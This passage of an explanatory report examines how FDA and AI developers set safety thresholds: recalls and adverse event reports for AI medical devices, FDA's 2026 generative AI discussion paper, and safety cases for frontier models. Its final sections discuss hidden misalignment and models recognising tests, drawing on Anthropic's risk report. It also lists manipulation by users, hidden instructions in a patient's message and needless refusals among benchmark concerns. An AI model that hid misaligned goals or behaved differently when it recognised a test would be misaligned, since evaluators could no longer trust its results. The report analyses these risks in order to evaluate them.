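The official categories can also be misleading. Both reports classed as deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but neither account linked the death to the meter. In another case, a hospital patient got a reassuring result from HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow from heart scans, and later needed an urgent procedure for chest pain. The company filed the case as an injury, but its investigation found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake, not the software. All 943 reports lacked the event's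 location and 32% lacked its date, so an outsider could rarely check such details against a hospital's records.

In the most recent count, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on FDA's list of 1,357 AI-enabled devices. At least 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse fetal ultrasounds, mislabelled fetal structures and matched them to the wrong body parts. It didn't mention harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

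A mention of software in an adverse event report, or the lack of one, is weak evidence about whether AI was involved. A report that mentions software may describe a frozen screen, and a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know that a model produced it.

| Reports examined | Period | Reports that point to AI or software |
|---|---|---|
| 266 | 2015 to October 2021 | 25 (9%) with an algorithm error as the main problem |
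| 429 | Published 2024 | 108 (25%) possibly related to AI, 148 (34%) impossible to judge |
| 943 | 2010 to 2023 | Not counted |
| 1,401 | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 115 (8%) that mention software |

The samples overlap and the definitions differ, so the percentages can't be averaged or read as a trend. They are also shares of reports, so they don't measure how often errors occur in use. If algorithm errors make up 9% of reports, the error rate could be one in ten scans or one in a million.

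### How often makers recall AI-enabled devices

A recall is a maker's removal or correction of a product that FDA considers in violation of the law. The correction can be a software update, as it was for TruDi. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the 950 devices on FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%).

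Those 60 devices were involved in 182 recall events. Lee and colleagues counted each combination of a recall number and a device as one event, so one fault in software shared by several products could count several times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Nearly all the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. By the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

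Makers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues describe this as about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The comparison is somewhat biased against AI-enabled devices, because many are so new that any recall has to be an early one. But in the study's survival analysis, which allows for the devices' different ages, 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk of a first recall therefore appears to be highest soon after clearance.

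Early recalls would fit the idea that FDA's review misses faults that show up quickly in practice. Lee and colleagues examined one possible reason, the lack of a clinical study. They recorded whether each device's public summary described a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, they found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6–4.7). If makers recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that they recalled about 10% of those without it.

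A later analysis by Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or the end of August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The study reports hazard ratios with 95% credible intervals. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a device that hasn't yet been recalled is twice as likely to be recalled as one in the comparison group, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within the interval.

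| Devices | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | Does the interval include no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 | Yes |
| Flagged in the CORE-MD tool | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 | No, but only just |
| Flagged in both CORE-MD and MAUDE | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 | Yes |
| Problems with incorrect use | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 | Yes |
| Problems with temperature | 0.45 | 0.03–1.26 | Yes |
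| Problems with labelling | 0.55 | 0.06–1.37 | Yes |

Only devices flagged in CORE-MD, a tool for tracking the safety of devices on the market, have an interval that excludes the possibility of no effect. The link with recalls isn't surprising, because the same fault can easily prompt both a safety report and a recall. Oddly, devices flagged in both sources have a lower estimate than those flagged in CORE-MD alone, which suggests that estimates based on 43 recalls are quite uncertain.

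Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information on clinical studies "was associated with a higher chance of recall". Their interval doesn't establish this, since it includes both a hazard 16% lower and one three and a half times higher. But their result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues either, because the model is designed to pull weak effects towards zero and the interval includes effects as large as 2.8. The evidence suggests a link, but one of the two studies could not confirm it.

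Neither study shows whether faults in the AI caused the recalls. Chen, Teng and colleagues come closest in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, which counts the causes FDA records. They found 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices and compared them with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. Software-related causes accounted for 75 of the AI-enabled devices' recalls (46%) and 9% of the others. Among the AI-enabled devices, the most common single cause was "software design", with 68 recalls, and another 37 recalls (23%) were still under investigation.

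Products that consist largely of software would be expected to have more software faults than hip implants or catheters. Chen and colleagues also compared AI-enabled devices with other software-related products, for which the share was 39%. The seven-point gap is less informative than it looks, because the researchers found many of those products by searching the recall records, including the recorded cause, for the word "software", which was bound to turn up recalls with software causes.

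None of the 42 causes in the comparison refers to a trained model. If a model missed too many bleeds and its maker recalled the product, FDA might well list the cause as "software design", the same as for a program that mixed up two patients' names. TruDi's curette fault is listed under "software design change". Readers therefore can't use the category to tell a weak AI component from ordinary bugs in the code around it.

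### Would a clinical study have prevented the recalls?

Lee and colleagues write that their results suggest the 510(k) process "may overlook early performance failures of AI technologies", and they propose more clinical testing before devices are sold. More testing would reduce recalls only if the lack of a clinical study leads to recalls, or at least to the faults behind them. Several other explanations fit the same numbers.

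The most important confounder is that FDA's list mixes complete scanners with standalone software. A CT scanner with an AI feature has moving parts, X-ray tubes and cooling systems that can fail. Its maker may also have had less reason to run a clinical study, because bench tests can answer many questions about image quality. Scanners could therefore have more recalls and fewer studies, even if the studies made no difference to recalls. In an invented example, makers recall 15% of scanners and 3% of software products, whether or not the product had a clinical study.

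| | No study reported | Study reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 135 of 900 recalled (15%) | 15 of 100 recalled (15%) |
| Standalone software | 9 of 300 recalled (3%) | 21 of 700 recalled (3%) |
| All devices | 144 of 1,200 recalled (12%) | 36 of 800 recalled (4.5%) |

Studies have no effect in the example, yet the combined figures give an odds ratio of 2.9, about the same as the published 2.8. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because radiology includes both the scanners and most of the software. Their list of causes includes 27 recall events for physical or biochemical hazards, which testing the AI component on stored images would hardly have prevented.

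Company size is another explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Their odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies, a stronger association than the one for missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too early. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 scans will appear about 100 times a year in a product that handles a million scans a year, and may never appear in one that handles 5,000. The study did not adjust for how many units each company had sold or how often hospitals used them.

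Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault and tracing it to the product. Staff notice at once when a scanner's arm moves by itself, but a gradual fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed for months. The maker may then correct it in a routine update that nobody labels a recall, and the study would not have counted it. A company that ran a careful clinical study may also monitor its product more carefully, find more faults and issue more recalls. That would hide some of the benefit of validation, so its true effect could be larger than the published one.

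*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that AI-enabled devices have lower rates of adverse event reports and recalls than other 510(k) devices. The rates may be lower because the devices are safer, or because their errors are harder to notice than a broken implant.

A fairer test would cover only standalone software and only recalls for wrong results, and would count recalls per 100,000 scans. It could then compare products by the threshold they had to meet and by whether their makers had tested them at new hospitals. No published study appears to have done this. It would be difficult at present because only 60 devices have been recalled, and sales figures and many thresholds are private.

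### Has a recall ever raised a threshold?

No public record appears to show FDA or a maker raising an AI component's acceptance threshold because of adverse event reports or recalls. A reviewer may have asked for a higher threshold after seeing reports about an older product, but such discussions are confidential. FDA's recall records list the fault, the recorded cause and the maker's remedy, but not the score the product had to reach before sale or any higher score required of its next version.

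FDA also once wrote to healthcare providers to remind them of the intended use of imaging software that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain. It had evidence that some providers might not know what the software was for, and it warned that using it for other purposes could lead to misdiagnosis. A stricter accuracy test would have done little to correct this misunderstanding. The search behind the 266 reports covered such software and found no reports about it, so MAUDE is unlikely to have been FDA's main source.

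Lee and colleagues propose tying a device's clearance more directly to its performance in use. FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. For example, the bleed-finding software might be cleared for two years based on its test on stored scans, and its maker would have to show within that time that its sensitivity in hospitals was still above 80%. The threshold would become a continuing requirement. The main difficulty is that makers of products with few users might not record enough bleeds in two years to pass, and hospitals could lose software that works.

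Babic and colleagues want regular reports about performance in place of a sole reliance on individual incidents. Every three months, makers would report significant changes to the training data or to where and how hospitals use the product. They would look for three problems in particular:

- the relationship between a patient's data and the disease changes, for example when a hospital moves a tool built for general admissions to intensive care;
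- the mix of patients changes, as when a device developed on obese younger men is used on older men who aren't obese;
- similar patients get very different results, for example because a skin cancer program reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin.

The proposal leaves open whether the maker or FDA should set the benchmarks for these reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that FDA start with draft guidance and ask the industry for comments.

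Regular reports could include the number of cases the software got right, which MAUDE lacks. If 50 hospitals each ran the bleed-finding software on 1,000 scans a quarter, and 2% of the scans showed a bleed, there would be 1,000 bleeds in each quarter's data. If the software found 750 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 78%, entirely below an 80% threshold, so the maker could detect the problem within three months. With a triage product, a radiologist reads every scan anyway, so the radiologists' reports could be used to identify the bleeds the software missed. They would not reveal bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed.

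A report like this would only help enforce the current threshold. To justify a higher one, FDA or the maker would need evidence that patients are harmed even when the software meets the current one. As in the TruDi calculation, the accuracy needed depends on how many errors clinicians catch, so the threshold should rise if monitoring shows that they catch fewer than the maker assumed. Makers could collect data on this by recording how often clinicians overrule the software and who was right. Neither the adverse event form nor the proposed quarterly report covers this information.

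## How might thresholds be set for generative AI devices?

When software flags a bleed on a head scan, the flag is either right or wrong, so the maker can compare the share of correct flags with a threshold such as 80%. A chatbot that advises patients may have many acceptable replies to one question and may give a different reply each time. FDA has not settled how to set a threshold for such a device. UpDoc, a cleared product whose maker says it uses a language model, has no public accuracy threshold for that model. In August 2026 the agency published ideas for testing generative AI devices but did not set a threshold.

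### UpDoc keeps the model away from the dose

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters a treatment plan that includes the insulin type, maximum dose, glucose targets and rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app replies with the next dose. FDA cleared it in December 2025, 85 days after receiving the 510(k). The predicate, Hygieia's d-Nav System, has much the same function, but its patients enter data on a keypad or through a linked glucose meter.

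Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed clinical protocol. Under this interpretation, which draws partly on a patent, the language model turns "I was one-fifty before breakfast" into a glucose reading, and ordinary software calculates the dose from the clinician's plan. By default, the dose can't change by more than 20% at a time. The app doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

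FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists "Not applicable" under both clinical studies and non-clinical performance. The company tested the software and its cybersecurity, and studied whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. The public documents give no scores for these tests and no figure for how often the conversation software records a wrong reading.

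The only numerical thresholds are in UpDoc's predetermined change control plan, so they apply to later versions. An updated version must pass 100% of its automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors, and the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

Requirements like these suit ordinary code, which either converts a unit correctly or doesn't. For a model that processes speech, the strictness of a "zero errors" requirement depends on how many cases are tested. If a tester ran 368 spoken entries without a mistake, the 95% confidence interval would still include an error rate of 1%. At that rate, a patient who reported two readings a day would have about seven wrong ones on record each year. If the model recorded 250 as 150, the dose could be wrong even if the calculation were flawless, although the 20% limit would reduce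 the harm.

It is unclear whether FDA regards UpDoc as a generative AI device. In June 2026 the company announced that it had the first cleared software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In September a spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The statements could both be true if FDA doesn't count a device as generative AI when its language model only collects data, but neither FDA's decision summary nor the company's mentions a language model. Keeping the model out of dosing decisions also let UpDoc use an ordinary predicate, so nobody had to decide how good generated medical advice should be.

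### The August 2026 discussion paper and its risk grid

FDA addressed how thresholds might be set for generative AI devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. FDA states that the paper does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect from makers or address whether the ideas fit FDA's current legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many people had expected draft guidance. FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after a first discussion paper in 2019, so formal policy on generative AI could also take years.

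Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes FDA as saying that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". Medical schools, similarly, don't test students on every possible patient. FDA therefore proposes a "competency-based" approach, in which a device passes something like an exam, shows that it works in realistic conditions and undergoes further checks after sale.

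The amount of testing would depend on both what the software does and the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The software may give information without recommending anything, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports some of FDA's examples of where software falls on the grid. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low, while advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, even though the software only produces text in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A maker can't lower its software's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because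 a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) compares the grid's two axes with the likelihood and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The more independently software acts, the fewer chances anyone has to catch its errors, so the first axis is a rough proxy for the catch rate in the earlier navigation example.

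But a device's position on the grid doesn't determine its threshold. Covington points out that FDA doesn't describe how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to Classes I, II and III. A company that knows its chatbot is "high" still doesn't know whether to aim for 90% or 99.9%.

Even a device's position on the grid can be debatable. FDA places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid, and UpDoc gives patients such instructions, yet FDA cleared it without clinical testing. One reviewer might rank UpDoc high because a wrong dose is dangerous, while another might rank it lower because a clinician wrote the plan.

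### Ten elements and five kinds of confirmation

The exam part of the proposal, which FDA calls benchmarking, covers up to ten elements, depending on what the device is for. The table is based on Innolitics' account.

| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | False reassurance, too little or too much urgency |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift in long chats, needless refusals |
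| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence, failure to defer to a clinician |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Working with numbers | Doses by weight, unit conversions |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, coercive wording |
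| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased questions |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct | Multi-step tasks | Noticing a tool's errors, stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

The device maker would fix its methods and acceptance thresholds before testing. It would then test the finished device, set up as patients or clinicians will use it, and not just the underlying model. People independent of both the device maker and the model's developer would grade the answers.

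Each element needs its own threshold, because an average can hide a dangerously low score on one of them. A chatbot that scores 95% on each of nine elements and 50% on recognising emergencies averages 90.5%. Recognising emergencies also needs separate thresholds for missed emergencies and false alarms, because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergency by sending every user to hospital.

Separate thresholds for each element make it much harder for a device to pass. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a device that is as good as its maker expects has about an 11% chance of passing them all. To raise that chance to 90%, each test must have about 99% power. If the goal is 80% and the device's true score is 90%, 99% power requires about 220 cases per element, compared with 108 for 80% power. Ten elements would require about 2,200 cases in total, though the number could be lower if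 some cases test several elements at once.

After benchmarking, the maker would confirm that the device works in clinical conditions. FDA lists five ways, in rising order of rigour and of exposure to patients:

- running the device on stored inputs from real patients, with synthetic ones added where data are scarce;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody caring for patients sees its output;
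- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- review by clinicians of the device's output on real cases;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, but the less expensive methods each miss something that affects the threshold. Testing on stored messages can't show how a patient would have answered the chatbot's next question. Shadow deployment measures how often the software is wrong in a real clinic, but not how often a clinician would have noticed, because no clinician acts on the output. A maker that wants FDA to take human oversight into account would still have to measure that oversight another way.

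### A panel of clinicians or the median clinician

When an output has no single correct version, such as a draft radiology report or advice about a headache, FDA suggests two comparators: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". The device would have to do at least as well as the comparator on the same task.

The choice could decide whether a device passes. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients describe their symptoms, and independent graders judge whether each piece of advice is acceptable.

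| Who gives the advice | Acceptable answers out of 100 | Does software that scores 84 match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of specialists | 94 | No |
| Median specialist | 88 | No |
| Median family doctor | 78 | Yes |

FDA recognises that makers will have to choose whether to compare their software with generalists or specialists. A sensible comparator is whoever the patient would otherwise have seen. Software for a town without a cardiologist could reasonably be held to the family doctor's score of 78, but in a heart clinic the same software would replace better advice with worse. Makers also need to set a margin for how far the software can score below the doctor and still count as performing as well. With a margin of five points, software that scores 73 could count as matching the family doctor.

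If the comparator is the median clinician, software can pass while being worse than half of all clinicians. The comparison also gives every error the same weight. The family doctor's 22 unacceptable answers might mostly be unnecessary referrals, while the software's 16 might include five missed heart attacks. A maker could add a second, much stricter threshold for dangerous errors.

A panel can also serve as the reference standard, and the device then passes by agreeing with it. Disagreement among doctors limits how high the threshold can sensibly be in that case, as it does for outlines of a bleed. FDA also raises the option of scoring the clinician and the device together, which would suit products that assist a doctor.

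### Where would the numbers come from?

Lenz's main objection is that FDA doesn't explain how makers would derive acceptance thresholds. Under the quality rules, thresholds should come from the device's written requirements. For a dose calculator, a requirement might be "never recommend more than the maximum dose", which directly gives the threshold. FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a chatbot, which can have endless possible conversations. In Lenz's view, this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing methods.

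The objection is strong, although the comparators partly address it. A maker can measure what family doctors achieve and use that as the threshold for clinical advice. But some elements have no clinician benchmark. For example, clinicians aren't vulnerable to hidden instructions in a patient's message, so there is no median clinician failure rate to use. For those elements, the maker could work backwards from a tolerable injury rate, as in the navigation example, but someone would still have to decide what rate is tolerable.

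FDA also leaves open how many cases are enough and asks for suggestions. Repeated runs make this harder to answer. A maker that asks 100 questions ten times each has 1,000 answers but far fewer than 1,000 independent cases, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182 separate questions. The repeats help measure consistency, but they are a poor substitute for more questions.

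Grading thousands of free-text answers is expensive. FDA's independence rules would also apply to a grader "that is itself an LLM", so the agency has not ruled out automated grading. Innolitics wants makers to have humans grade perhaps 1,000 reports, then use those grades to train a model that grades the rest. It proposes that human auditors check the model against a standard above 95%. Even that may be too low when errors are rare. If 200 of 10,000 answers are unsafe and the grader judges 95% of each kind correctly, it will catch 190 unsafe answers and wrongly flag 490 safe ones. The measured failure rate would be 6.8%, when the true rate is 2%. Clinicians could correct most of this error by checking the 680 flagged answers, but they would still miss the ten unsafe answers the grader passed.

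In the clearances of older AI devices, each maker picks its own test cases. A shared benchmark would let a reviewer compare two products directly. But a public benchmark's questions may already be in the internet text a model was trained on. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right. If it would score 72% on new questions, it scores about 80% overall, enough to reach an 80% goal. FDA acknowledges this risk, and also that public benchmarks can become too easy or fail to represent real patients.

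One remedy is to test devices on data their makers haven't seen. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment. This would change current practice, in which the maker usually holds both the software and the test data. The third party would still have to replace test questions regularly, as with any reused test set.

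### When another company owns the model

Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a large general model that another company trains and updates. If that company changes the model, the medical device may behave differently even though its maker has done nothing. If the device passed its acceptance test before the change, that result applies only to the old version.

FDA holds that the device maker must show that the finished device is safe and effective, whoever built the model. It asks how makers should detect changes that an outside developer makes to the model, and suggests contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require advance notice of changes or let the maker keep using a fixed version. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which would catch a sudden drop but could miss a rare new error. FDA is also considering how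 much oversight a change should need, from a record in the maker's own files to FDA authorisation before release. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but the maker may not know what the model's developer is planning.

FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to give reviewers more information. The model's developer would send FDA confidential details, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. It might describe the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups and a commitment to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares it to a system for drugs that lets a gel capsule maker show FDA its recipe without revealing it to others.

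A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It could help a reviewer judge whether a threshold is high enough, for example by showing that the model often confuses two drugs, but hospitals and patients couldn't read it. FDA also refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". A general chatbot company may earn little from medical devices and see mainly legal risk in listing its model's failures. The promise to announce updates is probably the most useful part, and a device maker could get that by contract without FDA.

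### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once patients are using it. The maker might repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for gradual declines in performance. FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring.

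Innolitics, which has lobbied since 2024 for less study before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, but its argument has merit for software that changes every few months.

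The trade is less attractive when errors are rare and serious. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, and patients hold 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review 200 of them each month, they have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous reply in the first month. After five months, the chatbot has given dangerous advice about 500 times, and there is still a 37% chance that the clinicians have seen none of it. Adverse event reports are unlikely to reveal what the clinicians miss, since they seldom capture wrong answers. A larger test before sale would expose nobody to that advice. The trade therefore suits the low end of the risk grid much better than the high end. It also needs its own threshold, a score at which the maker must withdraw the device.

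Lenz doubts that FDA will follow through. Earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept that. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

FDA's TEMPO pilot is already a small version of the trade. Companies in the pilot can collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

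### What the comments say

FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contains the most detailed objection from industry. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It worries that makers will design products to fall just inside a lower category. It also rejects general claims of "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

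Task-specific tests would be closer to how FDA reviews AI devices now, and they make it easier to say what a threshold measures. Their weakness is that patients may ask a chatbot to do things its maker never listed as tasks. Task-specific tests may differ less from FDA's ten elements than they appear to, because several of the elements are already fairly specific and FDA would choose among them according to the intended use.

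The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. FDA is considering doing so because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that a tool that collects points for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible because the patient's inability to check matters most when no clinician sees the output before the patient acts on it.

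Provider groups argue that developers, not clinicians, should be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This complicates the risk grid, which ranks software lower when a clinician supervises it. If clinicians can't properly evaluate the output, they will catch fewer errors, so developers shouldn't get a lower threshold for clinician supervision without evidence that it works.

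The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. Industry and doctors had already disagreed about generative AI before the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device makers' group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. AdvaMed also opposed prescriptive new monitoring rules for AI devices in an earlier consultation, according to MedTech Dive. If FDA relaxed testing before sale and industry then blocked strict monitoring, patients would face the extra uncertainty without the protection meant to balance it.

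Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots, including those outside the proposal, need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. A threshold for medical devices would not protect someone who takes a general chatbot's advice about insulin. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the emphasis on monitoring and said that vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience is "not always happening".

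FDA does not appear to have published a response since comments closed on 19 October. The department's spokesperson said in September that the paper would inform future guidance. Until that guidance comes out, a company with a generative device will have to propose its own threshold and defend it to FDA in private. Unlike makers of triage software, it will have no earlier clearances from which to copy a figure.

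## How do safety cases for general-purpose AI set thresholds today?

Companies that build general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, mostly write their own safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. These are usually capability thresholds, which describe something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Bleed-finding software has to reach its acceptance threshold of 80% sensitivity before it goes on sale, whereas a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. The AI company can then use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the model is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

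### A small safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. This example is invented and much shorter than a real safety case.

- Top claim: releasing the chatbot will not make it significantly more likely that someone with basic scientific training builds a biological weapon.
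  - Sub-claim A: the chatbot almost never answers dangerous questions. Evidence: expert testers tried 1,000 times to get a dangerous answer and succeeded three times. Threshold: a success rate below 1%.
  - Sub-claim B: the company closes an account before its owner can make more than 50 such attempts. Evidence: a trial in which staff posed as attackers.
  - Sub-claim C: outsiders can't steal the model and remove its safeguards. Evidence: a security audit.

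Three successes in 1,000 is 0.3%, and the 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.9%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the chatbot passes. But passing supports the top claim only if 1% is low enough, which depends on the rest of the case. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 50 attempts gets half an answer on average before losing the account. If the weapon takes 20 answers, the attacker needs about 40 accounts, and the company can argue that few amateurs would manage that. If sub-claim B is wrong and accounts stay open, the attacker can make the roughly 2,000 attempts from one account, and a script could do that in a day.

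A test score therefore supports a claim only if it meets a justified threshold, so the company has to justify the threshold as well as report the score. Similarly, the 96% accuracy in the navigation example was high enough only if surgeons caught 95% of the errors. The testers' attempts also have to resemble what real attackers would do. If someone published a trick that worked every time, the average of 0.3% would no longer be a good guide to real attacks.

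### FDA already asks for safety cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate, and a pump that runs too fast can kill the patient. FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports about these pumps from 2005 to 2009. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2014), later analyses showed that makers could correct many of the pumps' design problems while checking and testing their designs.

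FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014, first draft April 2010) recommends that makers include a safety assurance case in their 510(k). RAPS explains that each case needs a claim about the pump, an argument for the claim and evidence for the argument. A maker might claim that a software fault can't cause an overdose, argue that a separate circuit would stop the motor, and supply results from a test in which engineers triggered the fault 500 times. FDA's supporting statement for this paperwork request, *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), lists the kinds of hazard a case should cover, including electrical faults, software faults and user mistakes.

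No public study appears to show whether infusion pumps with an assurance case harm fewer patients, and adverse event reports alone could hardly settle the question. In August 2010, an FDA branch chief considered the early cases inadequate, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) notes that FDA completed a trial run of the cases before it wrote the final guidance, which also seemed to soften the expectation that makers always run clinical studies.

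The pump's maker writes the safety case, but an FDA reviewer reads it and can refuse clearance. Most safety cases for general-purpose AI have no reviewer outside the company with similar authority.

### From proposals to a published risk report

Several papers proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the model can't cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, argued that safety cases could inform both companies' own decisions and regulation. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. The argument goes from ways an attack could happen, to test tasks that stand in for them, to the model's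 results on those tasks.

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, for example a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people (an invented figure). In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not relying on them for decisions yet, because estimates of such rare events are too unreliable.

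Companies have since adopted the structured argument more readily than the numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed often. Outsiders can therefore no longer check a result against a test and pass mark that the company named beforehand.

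Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a safety case built as a tree. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models actually received, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges that two of the sub-claims show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

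Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before any evidence, and each of four pieces cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the pieces are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If one mistake would undermine them all, they count as a single piece, and the chance falls only to about 8%. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that it may be making one such mistake by underestimating how often models recognise tests.

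### Who writes the thresholds and who judges them

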